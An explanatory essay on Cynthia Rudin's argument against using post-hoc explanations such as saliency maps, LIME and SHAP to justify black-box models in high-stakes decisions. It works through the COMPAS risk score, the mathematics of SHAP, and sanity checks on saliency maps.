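# Cynthia Rudin's critique of post-hoc explanations: saliency maps, LIME and SHAP

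## Black boxes and the methods used to explain them

A machine-learning model is a formula that a computer fits to past cases to predict new ones. It might predict whether a borrower will default, whether a prisoner will reoffend, or what a photograph shows. Many of these formulas are too long or complicated for anyone to follow, so researchers have built tools that take a finished model and produce an account of its predictions, called a post-hoc explanation because it is made after training. Saliency maps, LIME and SHAP are among the best-known tools. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, holds that these tools do not show what the model computes, and that nobody should use them to justify an opaque model where a decision can deprive someone of liberty, health or money.

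Rudin came to this view through an engineering job. From 2007 she was lead scientist on a project by Columbia University and Con Edison, New York's electricity company, to predict which of the city's manholes would catch fire or explode. The data included barely legible repair tickets and cable records from the 1880s. She told Scallan (2026), in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, that she first tried a black box and "it was a disaster" because she was suggesting repairs that made no sense. When she switched to very simple models, the company's engineers could see what each model relied on and point out mistakes in it and in the data, and accuracy rose well above that of the black boxes. According to AIhub's report of her lecture on the project, *#AAAI2022 invited talk* (2022), when the model was tested on data it had not seen, acting on the top tenth of its ranked list could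 have prevented up to 44% of the incidents in that period.

*Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reports that the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, so the simple models had no meaningful advantage in a direct comparison. The gain came from the rounds of correction that a readable model made possible. We also can't tell from this project how a black box with a good explanation tool would have performed, because LIME and SHAP did not yet exist.

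Rudin first made the critique in that 2018 paper, which she wrote for a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. She expanded the paper into an article for *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. In June 2020 she gave a talk on the subject in the University of Melbourne's *MCDS Seminar Series* (2020). In the slides for another talk, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2021) summarized the argument as "Approximations are not explanations!" The fifth principle in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a survey of the field published later that year by Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), is to use interpretable models where possible for high-stakes decisions, rather than "explained" black boxes.

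Rudin's emphasis has since shifted to the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's name for the fact that many different models often fit the same data equally well. If many models fit, some of them are probably simple. According to slides from ECML PKDD (2025), a European machine-learning conference, optimizing for simplicity does not reduce accuracy on "a vast set of problems". INFORMS (2026), the professional society for operations research, reports that she built her April 2026 keynote on the same idea. This work supports the premise that black boxes are unnecessary, but it adds little to her case against explanations themselves, which has changed little since 2021. The journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, quoted approvingly by Guillaud (2026) in *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable*, considers that case still unanswered. He argues that either the explanations are always right, and the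 box is no longer black, or they are sometimes wrong, and nobody can trust them. This dilemma applies to an explanation presented as a substitute for the whole model, whereas LIME and SHAP try to explain only one prediction at a time.

### Black boxes, interpretable models and explained models

Rudin calls a model a black box if people cannot follow its working, either because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. Some models are both, but Rudin points out that the consequences differ. If a complicated model is public, we at least know which variables go in and can study its parts. Outsiders may not even be able to submit a test case to a secret model, however simple its formula. A company that wants to keep its model secret also has a reason to make it complicated, since rivals could easily reverse-engineer a short formula.

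The distinction also affects which explanation tools can be used. LIME has to run the model thousands of times, and a gradient saliency map requires access to the network's internals. An outsider can do neither with a secret model and has to work from whatever predictions have become public.

Rudin calls a model interpretable if its designers have constrained its form so that people can follow how it reaches a prediction. The right constraint depends on the field. For tables of meaningful variables, it usually means using few of them. For photographs, where limiting a model to five pixels would not help people understand it, it may mean comparing the image with known examples. One interpretable model is the 2HELPS2B score, which hospitals use to estimate the risk of seizures in critically ill patients. An algorithm chose its items and weights from data, but a doctor can add up the score mentally,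 and that sum explains the estimate. The score gives one point for each of five findings, such as a prior seizure, and two points for brief rhythmic discharges in the brain recording. According to Rudin's slides, a total of 0 means a risk under 5%, a total of 3 means 50%, and 6 or more means 95.3%.

An explained model, by contrast, remains a black box, and the explanation comes from something else, often a surrogate model, which is a simple model fitted to imitate the black box's predictions. Not everyone uses these terms as Rudin does. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a standard textbook by Molnar, mostly covers methods for black boxes.

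Explanations can be judged by their fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility. Fidelity is how closely an explanation's outputs match those of the model. Faithfulness is whether it identifies the variables and steps that the model actually uses. Plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. An explanation can easily have high fidelity without being faithful. Suppose a lender's model scores applicants by income alone, and in the lender's files rent always rises in step with income. A surrogate model could reproduce every score from rent, giving it perfect fidelity, but it would not be faithful because the lender's model doesn't use rent. An applicant who moved to a more expensive flat to raise their score would gain nothing. Fidelity is also much easier to check, because anyone who can run both models can measure it, whereas testing faithfulness requires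 some independent knowledge of how the lender's model works internally.

### How saliency maps, LIME and SHAP work

A saliency map is a picture marking the parts of an image that most affected a model's output. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced a widely known version based on gradients. A neural network that sorts photographs computes a score $S_c(I)$ for each class $c$, say "dog", from the pixel values $I$. Close to one particular photograph $I_0$, the score behaves roughly like a weighted sum of those values, $S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b$, and the weights are the derivatives

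$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

Each entry of $w$ is the rate at which the dog score would change if one colour value of one pixel changed slightly. Back-propagation, which is also used to train the network, computes all the entries in a single pass. A colour pixel has three entries, for red, green and blue. The method takes their absolute values and keeps the largest, so the brightness of the map at row $i$ and column $j$ is $M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$, where $k$ runs over the colours.

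A saliency map contains real information. Simonyan and colleagues used theirs to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 contest, although their network had learned only from image labels, not marked locations. They got 46.4% of the test images wrong, against 29.9% for the winner, whose system had more to learn from. But a bright pixel on the map shows only that the dog score is sensitive to that pixel. Because the map leaves out the gradient's sign, the viewer cannot tell whether making the pixel lighter in the image would raise the score or lower it.

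LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, and "model-agnostic" means that it needs nothing from the model except its outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explain a single prediction as follows:

1. Divide the input into pieces that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
2. Make many altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of pieces removed (in an image, greyed out).
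3. Run the black box on every copy and record what it predicts.
4. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a short linear formula to the recorded predictions, with the close copies counting most. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, for a black box $f$ and an input $x$, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that solves

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\ \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2 .$$

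Here $z$ is an altered copy of the original $x$, and $z'$ is the same copy written as a list with a one for each piece kept and a zero for each piece removed. The weight $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ from the original grows, and the user controls how fast by choosing $\sigma$. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity; in practice it caps the number of pieces the explanation can include.

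An example from Ribeiro and colleagues makes a good case for LIME. A classifier told messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. They also acknowledge that an explanation usually cannot be completely faithful unless it is a full description of the model, so they ask only that it match the model's behaviour near the case being explained. They use "local fidelity" and "local faithfulness" interchangeably for this, which hides the difference between matching the model's outputs and matching how the model produces them. LIME also cannot detect some behaviour, such as a model labelling pictures "retro" because they are sepia-toned, which removing patches of the image will never reveal.

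SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It produces feature attributions, meaning a number for each input variable that states how much the variable contributed to a prediction. The numbers are Shapley values, which game theorists devised to divide a team's winnings among its members. For variable $i$ out of a set $F$,

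$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\Big[f_x(S \cup \{i\}) - f_x(S)\Big].$$

The value $\phi_i$ is the average change in the expected prediction when variable $i$ is revealed, taken over every order in which the variables can be revealed one by one. The bracket is the change when $i$ joins the already known variables in $S$, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those variables come before $i$.

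The prediction with some variables left out, $f_x(S)$, is hard to obtain because most models need a value for every variable. Lundberg and Lee therefore define it as $E[f(z) \mid z_S]$, the mean prediction over the values the missing variables might take, given the known ones. This mean is hard to compute, so the usual shortcut treats the variables as independent and averages over the missing ones regardless of the known values. A cruder shortcut also treats the model as linear and plugs in the average value of each missing variable.

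Suppose a model outputs 1 if an applicant has both a job and savings, and 0 otherwise. Half of all applicants have a job, half have savings, and the two are unrelated, so the average output is 1/4. For an applicant with both, learning about the job first raises the expected output from 1/4 to 1/2, and learning about it second raises it from 1/2 to 1. The job's attribution is the average of those two increases, 3/8, and the same calculation gives 3/8 for savings. Adding both to the starting 1/4 gives 1, the model's output for this applicant. A reader can't tell from these attributions that the model requires both, because a different model, which adds 3/4 for a job and 3/4 for savings and subtracts 1/2, would get the same attributions for this applicant.

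Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind that satisfy three conditions. The contributions must sum to the prediction, an absent feature must get zero, and a feature's contribution must not fall if the model changes to rely on it more. LIME's attributions are also additive. Its regression yields Shapley values with one set of weights, but not with the weights that Ribeiro and colleagues chose.

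An explanation can be correct for one case and still mislead readers about the model. Let $f(x) = x^2$. At $x = 1$ the slope is 2, so a small increase in $x$ raises the output. At $x = -1$ the slope is $-2$, so the same increase lowers it. Both local explanations are correct, but they contradict each other if read as general statements about what $x$ does in the model. A LIME-style line fitted to points spread evenly around each case produces the same contradiction. A gradient map hides it by dropping the sign and showing 2 in both cases. If $x$ varies evenly between $-1$ and $1$, the average output is 1/3, and SHAP credits $x$ with 2/3 in both cases. Each method's answer is correct, but a reader could not learn from any of them that the model squares its input.

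### What Rudin says of each method

Rudin's 2019 article criticizes surrogate models and saliency maps. She argues that a surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user cannot tell which explanations are wrong. Even a surrogate that almost always agrees with the black box might rely on completely different variables. She concedes that saliency maps can help show which parts of an image are irrelevant, but objects that knowing which parts a network uses does not tell us how it uses them. The 2021 survey compares a saliency map to an estate agent who says that the price of a house depends on the roof and the backyard but will not say how. Rudin and her colleagues add that different saliency methods often give different results, which leaves it unclear whether any of them is right.

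The article never mentions LIME or SHAP. The survey mentions them in a footnote, which says that they are tools for explaining black boxes, that interpretable models do not need them, and that they therefore fall outside the survey's subject. The footnote does not claim that either method gets a model wrong, so anyone who cites Rudin for that criticism of SHAP has to infer it from her objection to approximations. In principle, that objection applies to both methods, because LIME fits a small surrogate model to each case, and Lundberg and Lee define an explanation model as an interpretable approximation of the original. Experiments are needed to show how inaccurate the two methods are in practice.

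Rudin would agree with Lundberg and Lee that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, but they disagree about whether complex models are needed. Lundberg and Lee note that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets. Rudin replies that the difference is usually negligible on tables of meaningful variables, and that for images, where neural networks do have the advantage, researchers can build interpretable networks that perform as well. She limits her claim to high-stakes decisions and troubleshooting, and does not object to using a black box to choose advertisements. She also suggests calling post-hoc explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends", which would solve part of the problem by removing a misleading name.

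Rudin makes three complaints about post-hoc methods when they are presented as explanations. First, they misstate the model. She believes this happened when the news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a secret score for the risk of reoffending, and concluded that it depended on race. Second, they leave out too much. For example, the same saliency map can explain equally well why a picture shows a husky and why it shows a flute. Third, they gain undeserved trust and lend authority to unnecessary black boxes. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards, although interpretable models did just as well on the data.

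## ProPublica's approximation of the COMPAS risk score, and the same problem in LIME and SHAP

Rudin's argument that post-hoc explanations misstate the model begins with surrogate models. If a surrogate matched the black box's output on every possible input, its owner could replace the black box with it. Anyone who still needs both must therefore have a surrogate whose output differs on at least one input, which is why Rudin writes that "explanations must be wrong."

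At the 90% agreement in her example, a surrogate misdescribes 100 of every 1,000 predictions. A person who receives only the explanation can't tell whether their prediction is one of those 100, so Rudin concludes that they have no reason to trust the explanation or the black box. In her slides, Rudin calls this "Double Trouble", because the user now relies on two models that necessarily disagree. The user also has to troubleshoot both when something goes wrong.

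The 90% figure is less damaging if the user can see both outputs, because they can discard the explanation when the black box and the surrogate rate a defendant differently. Rudin's stronger point concerns the 90% of cases where the two agree, since the surrogate may reach the same output by using different variables. She imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data she has worked with. A surrogate could then match the model fairly well with the rule "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black." A judge or defendant who read that rule would wrongly believe that the model uses race. Her real-world example is ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS.

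### What ProPublica found

COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and American courts use them in bail and parole decisions. The formula belongs to Northpointe, now called equivant. For its 2016 article *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and matched them to later arrests.

ProPublica's main finding was that COMPAS's errors differed by race. It counted any score of 5 or more as "higher risk". Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, 45% of black defendants had a higher-risk score, against 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants had a low score, against 28% of black defendants. These figures compare scores with what happened, so they don't depend on how COMPAS calculates the scores.

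ProPublica then checked whether other differences between the groups could account for the gap in scores. It fitted a logistic regression to data on 6,172 defendants, using race, sex, age bracket, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge and whether the person went on to reoffend to predict who got a higher-risk score. It reported that, with the other factors held equal, black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher-risk score. For COMPAS's separate violent crime score, the figure was 77%.

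The 45% comes from a coefficient of 0.477, which multiplies the odds of a higher-risk score by $e^{0.477} \approx 1.61$. For a man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences, a felony charge and no later arrest, the regression gives an 18% chance of a higher-risk score if he is white and 26% if he is black, which is 45% more. If he is instead under 25 with five prior offences, the chances are 76% and 83%, which is only 10% more. The published figure therefore fits the first kind of defendant but overstates the relative gap for those with long records.

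### The test on the Broward County data

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, repeated ProPublica's regression and also got a large coefficient for race. They argue that this doesn't show COMPAS depends on race, because ProPublica had sorted defendants into only three age brackets: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. An earlier version of the paper (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) reports that the median age at assessment was 27 for black defendants and 33 for white defendants. If black defendants are also younger within each bracket, the regression will count part of the effect of age as an effect of race. The 2018 version had wrongly said that ProPublica assumed a straight-line relationship with age.

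To find out how COMPAS treats age, they started from Northpointe's own guide for practitioners, which gives the violent score as a weighted sum. Age and age at first arrest lower the score, and everything else can only raise it. The lowest score at any given age should therefore belong to someone with no criminal history whose first arrest came at that age. Plotting these lowest scores against age shows what age contributes by itself. If the guide were accurate, the points would lie on a straight line, but they fell on a curve. For the violent score at age $a$, they estimated

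$$f(a) \approx \begin{cases} -0.205a + 1.815 & a \le 21.77 \\ -0.070a - 1.114 & 21.77 < a \le 34.51 \\ -0.040a - 2.151 & 34.51 < a \le 47.91 \\ -0.026a - 2.865 & a > 47.91 \end{cases}$$

On this curve, an 18-year-old scores 0.92 points higher than a 24-year-old with the same record, but ProPublica's regression treats the two as the same age.

Next they subtracted the age curve from each score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race as an extra variable. The table gives the typical size of the error (the root mean square) for four prediction methods.

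| Score and variables | Linear model | Random forest | Boosting | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, without race | 0.573 | 0.533 | 0.521 | 0.524 |
| General, with race | 0.562 | 0.524 | 0.506 | 0.514 |
| Violent, without race | 0.472 | 0.460 | 0.452 | 0.462 |
| Violent, with race | 0.464 | 0.447 | 0.443 | 0.447 |

Rudin and colleagues hypothesize from these small differences that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. But adding race reduced the error by about 2% to 3% in all eight comparisons, and a reduction of that size is compatible with a noticeable gap between groups. About half the defendants in ProPublica's regression were black. If the linear model's whole gain on the general score came from a fixed difference between them and everyone else, that difference would be about 0.22 points, since $0.573^2 - 0.562^2 \approx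 0.22^2/4$. For a defendant under 33, the estimated age curve for the general score changes by that much over about four years. Being able to predict COMPAS nearly as well without race therefore doesn't show that black and white defendants of the same age and record get the same scores.

Such a gap could arise even if race is not an input. The Broward data contain none of the 12 questionnaire items on work and education and none of the 10 on substance abuse. One of the missing questions asks how hard it is for the defendant to find a job above minimum wage. If COMPAS gives such answers a lot of weight, black defendants could score higher because of unemployment or poverty. Rudin and her co-authors raise this possibility and concede that only COMPAS's designers could verify their hypotheses. If an approximation's accuracy does not prove that the black box uses the same inputs, then their reconstruction,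 which is also an approximation, cannot prove that COMPAS does not use race.

### The replies from Northpointe and ProPublica

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, quote and answer Northpointe's response. The company called the equation in its guide "clearly informal" and said that variable transformations were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and her coauthors reasonably took this as a sign that COMPAS does transform age. Northpointe also objected that they had counted charges, while COMPAS counts arrests. When they switched to arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relationship between COMPAS scores and criminal history, so their first paper may have understated how much COMPAS relies on a defendant's record.

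The exchange also suggests that COMPAS is simpler than commonly thought. Rudin's 2019 article says that it uses more than 130 factors. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* says that most of the 137 questionnaire items are not predictors in the risk score, and Rudin and colleagues accept that the violent score uses at most 26 of them. By the company's account, COMPAS is a logistic regression on a few transformed variables, which would make it a black box only because it is secret.

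Northpointe had also attacked ProPublica's regression as misspecified. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that the regression was meant to find a possible relationship between race and high scores after controlling for other variables. One of those variables was whether the defendant reoffended in the next two years, which nobody could have known at the time of scoring, so ProPublica is very unlikely to have intended the regression to copy the formula. Rudin's description of it as an explanation model for COMPAS is unfair in that respect. But ProPublica also wrote that age, gender and criminal history cannot explain the racial gap, and the regression's three broad age brackets are too crude to support that claim.

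Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016) argue in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that ProPublica's statistics were faulty and failed to show racial bias in COMPAS itself. Rudin's slides attribute COMPAS's unequal error rates to the data, since black defendants in Broward County were younger and had more prior offences than white defendants. Rudin and colleagues tested a rule that predicts rearrest for everyone aged 24 or under. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for black defendants, roughly half the gap that ProPublica found for COMPAS. They add that a simple model using age and prior offences has a gap as large as COMPAS's. A score can therefore produce very unequal errors without using race. This explains the disparity, but black defendants who were not rearrested were still almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to be labelled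 higher risk.

### SHAP when two variables move together

Unlike ProPublica, someone using LIME or SHAP can run the model on new inputs, which should make it easier to separate the variables the model uses from those that are only correlated with them. Whether SHAP separates them depends on how it fills in the variables it leaves out.

In a simple example, a model has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either 0 or 1. In the data they are always equal, and both are 1 half the time. The model is $f = x_1$, so it does not use $x_2$. For the input $(1,1)$ the output is 1. The average output is 0.5, so SHAP has to divide the difference of 0.5 between the two variables.

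The conditional version follows Lundberg and Lee's original definition. Learning that $x_1 = 1$ raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. Learning that $x_2 = 1$ does the same, because $x_1$ must then also be 1. Whichever variable comes first gets the whole 0.5 and the other gets nothing, so the average over the two orders is

$$\phi_1 = \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 + 0) = 0.25.$$

Half the credit goes to $x_2$, which the model never uses. This is a simple version of Rudin's COMPAS objection, with $x_1$ as age and $x_2$ as race.

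The interventional version takes the usual shortcut of treating the variables as independent. Learning that $x_2 = 1$ now leaves the expected output at 0.5, because $x_1$ could still be 0 or 1. The attributions are $\phi_1 = 0.5$ and $\phi_2 = 0$, which correctly reflect the formula, so on this point the interventional version is more faithful than the original definition. Most people use this version, according to *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025).

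To get these numbers, however, interventional SHAP has to run the model on $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which never occur. Suppose a second model agrees with $f$ everywhere except at $(1,0)$, where it outputs 10. The two models behave identically on every real case, but for the input $(1,1)$ the second model's attributions are 2.75 for $x_1$ and −2.25 for $x_2$. These attributions describe the formula correctly but would badly mislead a user about how the model treats actual people. LIME runs the same risk, because its altered copies may also be unlike anything in the data.

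Rudin's objection that explanations use the wrong variables therefore applies fully to conditional SHAP and to regressions on observed scores, such as ProPublica's. Interventional SHAP assigns zero to any variable the model does not use, but its other attributions may depend on how the model behaves on impossible inputs.

### What a correct attribution leaves unknown

Even an attribution with no error may reveal very little about the model. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) reports a proof by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2024) that common attribution methods, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a neural network behaves.

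A model with one input shows how this can happen, since SHAP must give that input the whole difference between the prediction and the average. Suppose two models use only income and have the same average and the same prediction for one applicant, but a small increase in income would raise the first model's output and lower the second's. SHAP gives both the same attribution, so an applicant who used it to judge whether earning more would help would do no better than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues also found, by Oh's account, that methods designed for a specific question can do much better, so the result counts against general-purpose attributions more than against studying a model from outside.

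Günther and colleagues ask when an explanation tells its reader anything new. They start with a set $\mathcal{F}$ of models that the reader considers possible. Seeing the prediction narrows it to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$, the models that give this output for this case. Seeing the explanation narrows it further to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$, the models that would also get the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if

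$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}),$$

where $R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the models in a set can fit random labels on $n$ data points. Ruling out a few models is not enough. The ones that remain must be less flexible as a group.

By this standard, SHAP is uninformative if the reader knows only that the model is a decision tree, but informative if the reader also knows that the tree is shallow. Gradients are provably uninformative for differentiable functions in general, because anyone can bend such a function in a tiny region around one point, giving it any slope there, without changing its values at the other data points. The slope at that point therefore gives no information about the function elsewhere. The gradient becomes informative if the reader knows that the function has only gentle slopes and little curvature.

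This comes close to a mathematical version of Rudin's position, since it implies that local explanations help most when the model is already simple. But Rudin says that explanations must be inaccurate, whereas under these theorems even perfectly accurate ones can be useless. The theorems also apply to a reader who knows almost nothing about the model. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose how smooth or simple a model is, or give explanations that hold across a region around the case. Without such additions, they find it hard to imagine that local explanations would satisfy the right to an explanation in the European Union's AI Act.

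They also cite research showing that different explanation methods tend to give widely different results. Disagreement doesn't prove that any method is wrong. In the example with two equal variables, conditional SHAP gives 0.25 and 0.25, while interventional SHAP gives 0.5 and 0. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The disagreement becomes harmful when a lender defending a refusal can choose whichever result looks best. A developer can also deliberately manipulate LIME and SHAP to produce harmless explanations for a harmful model.

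### Whether an approximation has to be false

Oh accepts that post-hoc explanations are approximations but denies that this disqualifies them. Scientists learn from idealised models that are not strictly true, and Oh argues that explanations can work the same way if users know where the explanations depart from the model and test their implications. Oh adds that an interpretable model is itself a simplification of the world, so anyone who accepts one should be willing to accept an explanation that simplifies a model.

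The first part of this is a good answer to "explanations must be wrong" taken literally. The statement that a lender's model does not use postcodes can be true while leaving out almost everything about the model. Rudin shows that a simple explanation of a complicated model must be incomplete. An incomplete explanation becomes false only when someone presents it as the whole model or draws a conclusion it does not support. But if COMPAS does not use race, the sentence "You got this score because you are black" is false and cannot be defended as an idealisation.

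A court that uses a short points table may be relying on a poor prediction of who will reoffend, but the table is the rule that produced the score, so a defendant can check it line by line. When the score comes from a black box with a post-hoc explanation, the defendant faces the same uncertainty about the prediction and also doesn't know whether the explanation describes the rule.

Oh's main example shows where approximations work. Klein and colleagues used explanation methods on models that analysed pancreas tissue from people with type 2 diabetes. The explanations highlighted certain features of the tissue, which the researchers then measured directly. They found that the clusters of hormone-producing cells lay closer to fat cells in diabetic patients, after controlling for age, sex and body mass index. Even if the explanations had misdescribed the model, the measurements would still be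 valid. A defendant disputing a score has no equivalent check, because the dispute is about the model itself. Oh also limits the defence to scientific uses of models that researchers can inspect, which excludes COMPAS.

Rudin proposes calling these outputs "summaries of predictions", which lets people keep the approximations as long as they describe them accurately. This puts her closer to Oh than either position first suggests. Much of ProPublica's regression is accurate as a summary, since black defendants in Broward County did get higher-risk scores more often than white defendants in the same broad age bracket with the same number of prior offences. Conditional SHAP also becomes unobjectionable, because knowing either of two equal variables tells an observer the same amount about the output. But a person who asks which of the two to change needs to know that only $x_1$ will make any difference,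 and the summary doesn't include that.

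## The husky and the flute: saliency maps that look the same for different classes

An explanation can be true and still leave out too much to be useful. Rudin illustrates this in her 2019 article with a photograph of a dog and two saliency maps. One map marks the evidence that the animal is a Siberian husky, and the other the evidence that it is a transverse flute. The maps look essentially the same, so a reader can't learn from them why the network would choose either label.

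Rudin uses the husky and flute maps to illustrate her complaint that a saliency map shows only "where the network is looking". She also objects to the common practice of demonstrating a method with maps for only the correct class. A reader who sees only the husky map may trust both the map and the network. Seeing the flute map would undo that trust, because the method uses the same picture to support an absurd answer. The maps could be identical even if the network were always wrong.

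In the 2021 survey, Rudin and colleagues contrast the estate agent who mentions only the roof and backyard with an interpretable one. The interpretable agent would compare the roof and backyard with those of similar properties and show how that comparison led to the price.

Identical maps can still be accurate. If the same pixels raise the husky score and lower the flute score, a map that shows only the strength of each pixel's effect should look the same for both. The figure is therefore evidence that saliency maps are incomplete, which is a weaker criticism than saying they are unfaithful. It is also only one example, and its caption doesn't name the method or the network that produced it.

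### Why the maps coincide

Rudin's explanation is that saliency maps tend to highlight edges, and a photograph has the same edges whatever label the network is considering. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, worked through how this happens in a very small network. It slides one filter $w$, a grid of 3 by 3 weights, across a grey image $x$, replaces negative results with zero and adds up the rest to get a total $l$. Away from the border, the gradient at the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ is

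$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km},$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter's result was kept and 0 where it became zero. In an even patch of sky all nine values of $a$ are equal, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Where the sky meets a dark outline, some of the values switch and the gradient changes. The map therefore traces outlines even if the filter's weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only tentatively that the same principle applies to deep networks.

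Suppose a classifier used this total for both labels, with a husky score of $3l$ and a flute score of $-l$. Any change to the image that raised one score would lower the other. But if a gradient map ignored the sign and was rescaled to make its brightest pixel white, it would be identical for both classes. Real networks combine many such totals and weight them differently for each class, so their maps can be similar without matching exactly.

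### Tests with randomised networks

Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether the maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, with random numbers in 17 steps, working back from the output towards the input. At each step they measured how closely the new map resembled the original. A map that stays the same throughout cannot reflect anything the network learned. They repeated the test with smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

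In another test, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network was no more accurate than chance on new images. They then compared its maps with those from a network trained on the true labels. In medicine, if a map stayed the same when the network was trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not be explaining how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

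| Method | How it makes the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the class score at each pixel | Passed: the maps changed in both tests |
| Grad-CAM | Weights the patterns found by a late layer by their effect on the class score | Passed: the maps changed in both tests |
| Guided Backprop | Gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Failed: random weights made no difference, and shuffled labels left most of the digit marked |
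| Guided Grad-CAM | Product of Grad-CAM and Guided Backprop | Failed: random weights made no difference |
| Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients | Slope, or an average of slopes, multiplied by the pixel's value | Mixed: the outline survived but the signs changed |

The mixed results show how easily people can misjudge saliency maps by eye. With Integrated Gradients, the shape of a bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of the network. Yet the correlation between the old and new maps, with signs included, fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The bird stayed visible because the method multiplies gradients by the image. When the researchers multiplied an image by random noise, the image's structure still dominated the result.

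SHAP does better here than Guided Backprop. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that DeepLift SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, responds to randomised weights.

These experiments compare maps from two networks, whereas Rudin's figure compares maps for two classes from one network. A gradient map passes because it changes when the weights change, but it could still look the same for a husky and a flute, so passing doesn't answer her complaint. Failing would be a more serious problem than the one in her figure, because the map would hardly differ between a trained network and one that had learned nothing.

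### Disputes about the tests

It is unclear whether Guided Backprop should have failed. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that most ImageNet photographs contain one centred object. Even an untrained network may respond mainly to that object, in which case the trained and untrained maps agree because both correctly show what the network responds to. To test this, they paired a relevant image, such as an espresso, with an irrelevant one, such as a baboon, in each picture. They then trained a network to name the relevant image, with about 77% accuracy. For this network, both the plain gradient and Guided Backprop marked only the espresso, while for an untrained network they marked both halves, so Guided Backprop passed. Yona and Greenfeld still accept that a useful map must depend on the model, but they doubt that this requirement is strict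 enough to tell good methods from bad ones.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the weight test gives high scores to noisy maps. Two maps of random static have almost nothing in common, so a method that produced static would score nearly perfectly while revealing nothing about the network. Plain gradients resemble noise in this respect. They also showed that a faithful map should sometimes stay similar after randomisation. If a network's lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't respond to it either, whether their weights are trained or random, so an accurate map will leave the lake dark in both cases.

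Binder and colleagues then replaced parts of each image with a blurred copy, starting with those a map ranked highest, and recorded how far the network's score fell. Guided Backprop did much better than the plain gradient by this measure, the reverse of their order in the randomisation tests. But a map could do well here without reflecting the network's reasoning, because in a photograph with one central object, any method that finds the object will also find most of the pixels that matter.

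*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) proposes one fix for the problem shown by the husky and the flute. It makes the labels compete by using the gradients of all the class scores, instead of only the chosen one, and removing irrelevant pixels. With this change, Gradient × input and another established method pass the sanity checks.

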